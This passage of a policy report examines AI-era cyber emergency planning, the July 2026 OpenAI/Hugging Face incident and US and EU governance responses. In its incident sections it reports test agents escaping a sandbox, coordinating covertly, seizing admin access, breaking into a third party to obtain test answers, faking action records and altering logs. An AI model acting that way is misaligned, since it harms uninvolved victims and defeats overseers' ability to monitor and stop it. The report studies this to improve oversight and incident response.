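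As a precaution, operators usually install a patch on a few machines and watch them before extending it to the rest, with a tested way to undo the change. The other machines remain exposed in the meantime. A hospital could reasonably patch its email server the same day, since staff can use telephones for an hour if it fails. It could hold back the patch for its intensive care monitors until the manufacturer has tested it. Someone has to list which systems to patch immediately and which to hold back before the patches arrive.

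Emergency plans should also cover failed patches. When a hospital's records system crashes, patients have the same needs and staff need the same paper forms whether a criminal or a supplier's faulty patch caused the crash, the main difference being that a supplier will usually tell the hospital what went wrong.

### Infrastructure that depends on AI

Critical infrastructure is a target for AI-enabled attacks, and it has also begun to depend on AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI as becoming essential to managing power grids, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. The data centres that run the AI in turn need power, water and communications, so a failure in the infrastructure can disrupt the AI, and vice versa. For example, a grid operator might rely on an AI service to decide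 how to restore supply after a storm, but the same storm might have cut off the data centre that runs the service.

The paper compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing them to cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. The stakes depend heavily on what the AI controls. A model failure at a bank may trigger a needless fraud alert, while one at a water company may cut off the water supply. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace some workers in these industries, which would leave fewer chances to step in when it goes wrong. They want precautions built in now because changing the systems later would be much more expensive.

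The obvious precaution is to keep a way of running the service without the model, and there is good evidence that this can work for ordinary computers. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand, which was possible because the switches still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. Estonia's strategy keeps the manual controls, but the skilled staff are easier to lose, since a company that installs AI to save on wages will be tempted to let them go.

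Staff also need to practice the fallback. A water company could run one shift a month with the AI switched off and time how long its staff took to notice a wrong pressure reading. If they got slower from month to month, managers would have a warning that staff were losing the ability to work manually, even though the equipment for it was still there.

Operators also need to know when to stop trusting a model. The US Department of Energy has developed the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which lets utilities attack a model in safe conditions, measure how easily it misbehaves or leaks data, and compare it with other models. The department's Stormbreaker tool makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. A utility could use that point of failure to decide in advance when its staff should take over. Because both tools test the model, they give a utility little evidence of whether its staff could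 cope after taking over.

### How long the defenders' advantage lasts

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on the theory that defenders could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. In June Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's NCSC, described frontier models as a chance for security teams to "get ahead". He said government teams were finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). The record number of patches since then supports his view. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

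Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the same agency, was more pessimistic by September. He argued that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep up, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Raieste and colleagues likewise point out that defenders have a much smaller margin for error than attackers.

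The advantage is also temporary. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Counting from April, attackers would have an open model as capable as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in capability, so the date could be later. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier, which would give defenders until about the end of the year.

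On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it put down largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses. This fits the view that installing fixes is the worst bottleneck, since attackers have little need to discover new flaws while so many organisations have left old ones open.

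Developers can renew defenders' advantage with each new model by letting them use it first. In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model after finding critical hacking abilities in safety tests, and days later it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many defenders had complained that ordinary models refused to help them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But each new model also brings more flaws to fix, and new models come quickly. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

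The claimed temporary advantage is therefore probably real for Mozilla, Amazon and government departments that own their code and can repair it within days, but doubtful for rural hospitals and small water companies. They benefit when a cloud provider patches its own servers, but a published patch that they cannot install on equipment they run themselves may leave them worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. To extend the advantage to them, a government would have to use the months it gains to send technicians, replace equipment that nobody can patch, and take control systems off the internet.

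## Responding when AI agents cause the incident

The emergencies described so far mostly begin with a person who wants to cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, with some safeguards switched off. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to have no internet access. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

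Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party on their own from start to finish. It is debatable whether it was also a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. OpenAI began shutting the tests down within six hours of the alert that exposed the problem, but by then the agents had been able to reach the internet for 11 days.

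### How the two companies found out

OpenAI had several earlier warnings, according to its technical report of 26 August. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents leaving messages for one another on an internal server, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The server crashed late on 4 July under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

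The agents broke into Hugging Face between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. About 1,200 agents coordinated through the improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to a letter in which Casar (2026), a member of Congress, pressed OpenAI for answers.

Hugging Face detected the intruders through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through alerts. The company removed them, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing login details and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). At that point it did not yet know whose agents they were. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

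OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to the hacking test, which they began to stop. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that some matched those stolen from it. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. On 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, agents were still active and gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The companies might have linked the break-in to OpenAI sooner by comparing records, because Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. No public body is known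 to have compared the two sets of records.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. A smaller victim, such as a hospital, might not have the machines or staff to do that. Covino and colleagues want the federal government to arrange access to the strongest models for agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. That access would need to be in place before an attack.

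### Which public bodies knew, and what they could order

The table follows the incident from the first escape. It lists only the notices that the companies or officials have made public.

| Stage | Public body told | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| Early escapes and alerts at OpenAI, 26 May to 7 July | None known | Nothing, since it did not know |
| Hugging Face contains the break-in, by 16 July | Unnamed law enforcement agencies | A criminal investigation, but Hugging Face could not name a suspect |
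| OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face, 20 July | European Commission, at some point before publication | No investigation or fine under the AI Act until 2 August |
| OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | White House science adviser | No known AI-specific power to shut down a model |

The European Commission entry is based on an official's statement to reporters on 31 July, quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation after a briefing, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. OpenAI (2026) did not mention notifying any government in its first public statement. Casar had asked whether the company had shared information with law enforcement or any agency, and OpenAI named none in its 31 August reply.

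Under the American plan for cyber incidents, CISA would help Hugging Face while the FBI pursued the attacker. That division of work makes sense when the attacker is a criminal gang, but here the agents were OpenAI's. The company would have stopped them at once if someone had told it, so the quickest useful response was to call OpenAI. A national plan could prepare for such incidents by keeping a list of duty officers at AI companies and asking each company to check its own agents whenever a victim reports an attack that looks automated.

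Congress and the states began asking questions only after the announcement, too late to help contain the incident. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These inquiries may establish what went wrong.

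On 23 July, two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed giving federal officials a stronger power. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let officials intervene in an emergency and require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). OpenAI already had that ability in July. The federal power to intervene would have helped only if officials had known about the agents before 19 July, so early notice is at least as important as the power itself.

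### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission initially saw no sign that the incident was a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, which would have made reporting it mandatory. 李's *Hugging Face并非个案* cites Reuters for this 31 July statement. The Commission was also in contact with Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

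Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and could open formal cases that month or in January.

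Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the exemption covers this case because the test was internal and the model unreleased. He adds that the duty to report incidents applies only to models already on the market. He also points out that companies run their most demanding tests before release, so the law does not cover the tests most likely to go wrong.

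The Commission has some answers. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, though OpenAI blames the unreleased one for most of the activity. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from development, and people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do so. This requirement seems a stronger basis than the reporting duty, because a company that sells powerful models has to manage these risks continuously, while the reporting duty would require the Commission to show that this event was "serious", which it doubted in July.

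The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so the phrase is a weak basis for denying the exemption to a test that escaped by accident. Even if the Commission wins, its decision will come many months after the break-in. The decision could improve how companies run their next tests, but emergency planners still need a way to learn about a failure while it is happening.

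### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act covers incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Article 73 separately covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, and requires reports to national authorities.

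| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Stolen or altered model weights, or loss of control, causing death or injury; a catastrophe; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The same four kinds of incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
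| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, police or a public safety agency | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, also police or a public safety agency | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
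| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California deadlines come from the statute as published by Counsel Stack, and the penalty comes from CalMatters (2025). The law firm Wiley describes the New York rules in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In both states a "catastrophe" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

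A voluntary EU code of practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. The code, which OpenAI has signed in full, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI told the Commission about Hugging Face before its 21 July announcement, as the official said, its informal notice came well within the five days.

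SB 53 probably did not cover the Hugging Face incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category, deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say this category requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to elicit them, and in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk. They concluded in July that the law "arguably" did not apply.

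The case that deception occurred has grown stronger since then. Casar's letter of 2 September reports that outside investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs to avoid detection. The second condition is also arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking. But a lawyer could still argue for months about the third condition. New York's definition is nearly identical, so the RAISE Act would have left the same doubt if it had been in force. Any report it did require, though, would have been due 12 days sooner than under California's deadline.

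Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper problem with these definitions. A company may need a full investigation to establish whether its model was deceptive, but governments want reports partly so that someone will investigate. A better trigger for reporting would be an event that staff can observe when it happens. For instance, the law could require a report whenever a model gains internet access that its developer had denied it, whatever the model was trying to do.

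### Why a report is not a response

If SB 53 had clearly applied, OpenAI would have had to send California the date of the event, the reasons it qualified, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services would have reviewed the report and could have passed it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Nothing in the reporting section lets the office order a company to stop a test, inspect a repair or warn potential victims.

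The 15-day deadline would not have helped much either. If it had run from the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the break-in. If it had run from 20 July, when OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face, the report would have been due two weeks after the announcement.

Researchers had proposed more active procedures before the incident. Alejandro Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) sets out three phases, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. In the first, the law defines an incident, and before deployment the developer makes a case that its system does not threaten national security. In the second, the developer notifies a government agency of an incident within 24 hours. In the third, the agency helps change the developer's security and safety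 procedures to prevent a repeat.

Ortega wrote the proposal for systems already in use, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face incident unless lawmakers had extended it to internal testing. The table assumes that lawmakers had done so and that the 24 hours began when staff saw agents exceed their permitted access.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What the 24-hour rule could have added |
|---|---|---|
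| About 26 May | A team saw agents using the internet without permission | Officials ask how often this has happened and who can stop it |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue | Notice by 28 June, 13 days before the break-in; officials press for a pause |
| 5 to 7 July | Staff found agents in control of a server, repaired it and restarted the tests | Notice by 6 July; outside experts check the repair before the restart |
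| 19 to 20 July | Staff stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | Officials compare the notice with Hugging Face's report to law enforcement |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its plan of action | The agency helps revise the plan and checks that OpenAI carries it out |

The best opportunity was probably on 5 July. By then OpenAI's responders had opened a security incident and had clear evidence that agents controlled a server, so they could hardly have missed the trigger. Pausing a test only delays research, so officials could reasonably ask for a pause on much weaker evidence than they would need to disconnect a hospital.

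However, an outside check might also have failed. OpenAI's own staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the agents found another way out within days. The agency would have needed experts who could see that closing known gaps was not enough, because the agents could look for new ones. After its staff cuts, CISA might struggle to provide such experts at a day's notice.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) applies emergency planning to detecting that an AI system has escaped control, escalating the warning to people who can act, and containing the system and limiting the harm. In the Hugging Face case, escalation seems to have been the weakest stage. OpenAI's tools and staff had detected unusual behaviour by early July, but the executives in charge of incident response did not yet realise that the agents were coordinating.

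OpenAI is writing a protocol for such cases. It will set severity levels, list the behaviours that staff must escalate, and settle who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The behaviours include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Lawmakers could require companies to notify government of similar behaviours, so that companies would not have to run two separate systems. OpenAI's list of decisions includes notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but does not mention governments.

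The new federal task force on AI is working on a notification protocol and on how AI-powered attacks are reported. A protocol could have shortened the Hugging Face incident only if it had brought both companies' information to the same office, with someone on duty over the weekend who could call OpenAI.

### Objections to broad reporting

A duty to report every misbehaving agent could produce more reports than officials can read. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Küsters similarly argues that when a company's monitoring raises an alarm across millions of test runs, staff have little idea which runs are dangerous. If companies passed every such alarm to a government office, a serious warning could go unread there as easily as one did at OpenAI.

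Governments can reduce the reporting load by setting different deadlines for different kinds of incident. A company could give notice within a day when an agent gets out of its test environment or into someone else's system, and report the number of failed attempts every few months. New York will already require large developers to send quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Arnold and Llerena also suggest a brief first notice with details to follow, so that engineers can concentrate on containment.

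Companies also worry that their reports will be used against them. A report can give grounds for a regulator's fine or a victim's lawsuit, so lawyers may advise staff to write down as little as possible. Laseter, quoted by UVA Darden, warns that rules that unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting could leave governments and industry knowing less. OpenAI published a detailed account without a clear legal duty to do so, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. OpenAI's openness is therefore weak evidence that companies would voluntarily report an incident nobody else had noticed.

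Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that promptly reports that an agent escaped and was contained, while leaving the company liable if its agents harm someone or if it hides the incident.

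The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies a related protection by limiting their liability when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or one another. Congress let the law lapse on 30 September 2025, then renewed it until 30 January 2026 and again until 30 September 2026. A company's lawyers have reason to be cautious about protection that Congress keeps extending by only months. It is also unclear whether the law would protect a developer describing misconduct by its own agents, rather than a victim describing an attack.

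Secrecy is harder to resolve. A detailed report may reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to repeat a break-in, so California exempts incident reports from its public records law. But Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws also limit what officials can share about how companies use models internally, which could leave a warning with a state office that can't act on it. They want the information to reach federal agencies and allied governments, with public versions where possible, because outside experts had asked many of the most useful questions about Hugging Face. It would be sensible to publish what happened and how long the response took, but share the technical method only with organisations that need to repair the same weakness.

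### Near misses and the British gap

Incidents that do no measurable damage are the hardest to classify. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it, and sent the Commission an incident report. A Commission spokesperson would not give the report's date, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the "without undue delay" standard.

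Nothing was stolen and nobody was hurt, so neither the American laws nor the EU code sets a clear deadline for such a case. But the wiki was a valuable warning. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) places it in May, before the Hugging Face attack, and agents used a shared message board in both incidents. If OpenAI had spotted the wiki in May and reported it to a body that warned other developers, those developers would have known to look for hidden messages between agents. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so besides a reporting duty, governments would need a way for outside researchers to report what they find. California has one under SB 53, which lets members of the public submit reports.

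Britain has no equivalent law for AI developers. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in *AI incident reporting* that the science and technology department lacked central, up-to-date information on AI incidents. It proposed that government bodies report problems with the AI they use in public services, and that the department build the capacity to investigate incidents, perhaps beginning with a pilot database. AISI finds some problems through its own tests, including the cheating it reported in July, but laboratory tests cannot show how often agents misbehave inside companies.

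The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require essential services to report a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72. It would also cover some near misses, because an incident would count if it could have had a significant effect. But those duties fall mainly on the organisations that run services, such as hospitals and data centres. If an escaped agent broke into an NHS trust, the trust would have to tell the authorities within a day, but the agent's developer might not have to tell them anything. British officials could then, like Hugging Face on 16 July, be able to describe the attack without knowing whom to call to stop it.

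## How the United States is organising its response

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the clearinghouse for software flaws. The same day, OpenAI published a plan for governing frontier AI that included a "whole-of-government" resilience strategy. Politico had published a nearly identical draft of the order on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore had time to take the draft into account, and it welcomed the order as an important step. The White House and six AI companies reached an accord in September, and a federal task force on AI followed in October. So far these measures have done more to give officials an early look at new models than to settle who would lead the response to an emergency.

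### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a federal safety law modelled on those of California, New York and Illinois. It also calls for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. OpenAI argues that these measures would not remove every risk, so the country also needs a resilience strategy. The strategy it proposes has five elements, most of which could benefit OpenAI's business.

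| Element | What the government would do | How OpenAI could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Give developers legal certainty to share threat information and lessons from incidents; plan joint responses with other democracies | Less legal risk when it works with competitors |
| Computing power | Tighten export controls on chips; invest in computing and energy | Weaker Chinese rivals and more capacity at home |
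| Limits on government use | Bar frontier systems that nobody has evaluated from government devices and sensitive contracts | An advantage over rivals that have not been through testing |
| Defences that outpace attacks | Invest in AI-based defences against disease and cyberattacks, and in rapid response | More customers for its security products |
| Preparation for later risks | Study further ideas, such as playbooks for containing a model | Little direct benefit |

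The proposals can still be right despite these interests. Better defences would protect a hospital from an attacker using any company's model, including a Chinese one that no American law could reach. The case for counting export controls as resilience is weaker, because they may slow a rival's progress but would not help the hospital restore its records after an attack.

The strategy is incomplete as an emergency plan because it has no lead department, budget or programme of exercises. It also lists containment playbooks among the ideas for agencies to study later, yet OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face less than six weeks after the company published the proposal. Under the proposed federal law, companies would report serious safety incidents "involving deployed models". OpenAI attributes most of the activity at Hugging Face to an unreleased model, so its proposal would have left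 much the same doubt as the state laws did about whether the incident had to be reported.

OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal law is in place. Its argument is reasonable, since a company with a single incident to report may soon face different deadlines in California and New York, and one national rule would be simpler. But New York could choose a shorter deadline than California's only because no federal law prevented it. If Congress passed a weak law, or failed to update a good one, no state could fill the gap. OpenAI describes the state laws as a starting point for federal legislation, so the merit of its proposal depends on how much Congress adds to them before removing the states' power to legislate on these risks.

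The proposal's most demanding requirement is that the most capable models undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the company could go ahead without penalty. The budget would therefore matter as much as the legal duty, because with too few testers CAISI would miss its deadlines and companies would release their models untested.

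### What the executive order tells agencies to do

The order assigns work to agencies across the government. The table combines the order's text from the Federal Register with the Congressional Research Service's list of lead agencies and dates.

| Task | Lead | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
| Prioritise the defence of military systems | Defense Department | 2 July |
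| Issue binding security directives to civilian agencies; help states, local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools | CISA | 2 July |
| Form the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for existing grant money for AI that detects flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
| Develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities | NSA | 1 August |
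| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury | 1 August |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Prioritise prosecutions of AI-assisted computer crime | Justice Department | No date |

At least one task finished late, since the administration announced the clearinghouse on 14 July. The access framework existed by 9 September, but it is unclear whether agencies had completed it by 1 August. There is little public evidence either way for the other tasks. Some tasks, such as the instruction to "prioritize" the defence of military computers, have no obvious finishing point, so their completion would be hard to verify.

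The early access arrangement applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify based on how good they are at hacking, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model that gave excellent help with virology but was ordinary at hacking would not qualify, so the arrangement does little to prepare for the biological attack discussed earlier.

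Suppose a company plans to release a new model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. During development, it could ask the government whether the model was likely to qualify. If so, it could give officials access up to 30 days before the March release, from 30 January at the earliest, and work with them to choose the banks and power companies. Industry had argued that a longer review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

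Thirty days should be plenty of time to test whether a model can break into computer networks, since AISI's quickest successful run against its hardest simulated network took just over five hours. But it gives a power company little time to act on the results, particularly if the company has to wait for a safe moment to install patches. The warning is most useful if the government has already listed what each industry should do in response, such as disconnecting remote access or calling in extra technicians.

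All of this depends on the developer's consent. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, advance clearance or permit for new models. If the NSA found that a model could take over a power company's network, officials could ask the developer to delay the release, but the order would not let them require a delay. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the NSA sets narrow criteria, or if the review is too short.

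Companies may still have good reasons to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, but does not say what power the administration used. So the government has been willing to go further than the order's voluntary language suggests. But a power is more useful in an emergency if officials and companies know in advance when it applies, who can use it and how a company can appeal.

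The previous administration relied less on voluntary cooperation. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. It did so under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in the new order resemble those in the old one, but that the focus has moved from AI safety (including whether models behave according to human values) to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

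### Two offices for testing models

The order gives the main decision about a model to the NSA, while OpenAI wants CAISI to be the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI already had its own agreements with AI companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Earlier agreements covered Anthropic and OpenAI.

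Involving both offices makes sense because the NSA knows more about how hostile governments attack networks, and CAISI can discuss its methods more openly with outside scientists. But each might assume the other has run a test that neither has. For instance, the NSA might test whether a model could attack a water company while CAISI tests whether it would help a novice grow a virus, and neither might test whether the model could escape from its developer's computers. A national plan should name the office responsible for each kind of test and the office that warns the rest of government when a model fails.

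| Question | OpenAI's proposal | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses models? | CAISI, with certified outside assessors | The NSA, through a classified process |
| Which dangers count? | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development | Hacking |
| Do developers have to take part? | Yes, once CAISI is ready | No |
| Can officials block a release? | No | No |
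| What does the public learn? | Developers publish the findings and their response | The order does not require publication |
| Who provides the money? | Congress, in an amount OpenAI does not specify | Agencies, from existing budgets |

Neither would let officials stop a release, so a company could still release a model the government considers dangerous. That may be the right balance, since a power to block models could also delay useful ones or favour companies with political connections. But it makes planning for the consequences more important.

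Secrecy has also made the American arrangement harder to assess. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups asked Trump to publish the access framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some details might have to stay confidential but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that rules known only to the largest developers would disadvantage smaller and open-source ones, and that Congress needed the framework to write a law.

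This request seems fair, because publishing who runs a hacking test, how long it lasts and what happens after a bad result would carry little risk and would let a hospital or state government know whether to expect a warning. The questions themselves would be riskier to publish, since they could help developers train their models to pass the test or give attackers ideas.

### The September accord

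On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

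- **Controls on the model.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems or help with biological or chemical weapons.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An outside auditor.** An independent organisation assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

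Before the Hugging Face break-in, an internal team responsible for following up alerts might have questioned OpenAI's decision to let the test continue, and an auditor might have noticed that the staff on call had no clear rule for pausing one. The board committee's independent directors could overrule executives who ignored safety warnings, provided that the warnings reached them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

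The accord originally had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The White House did not set a date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline without an audit of any model. The auditors may also have little to measure against in their first month, because the companies have until the end of January to write the standards.

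The controls must monitor models "around critical areas", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined those areas and that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

The people involved disagree about how much the accord achieves. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", as Basu reports. The text allows for the possibility that Congress or regulators will later turn the measures into rules.

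Amodei's description seems more accurate. The accord commits companies to useful precautions at their own expense, and it covers misbehaving agents, which the June order mostly leaves out. But companies that break it face only embarrassment, and its four layers all operate inside or around the company. They do not settle what the government would do after a model causes damage, and they have no effect on someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

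### The October task force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, as Ruberry reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the group would study AI's risks and opportunities and prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

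The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period in which to settle how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so its time runs out on 12 February 2027. It asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure;
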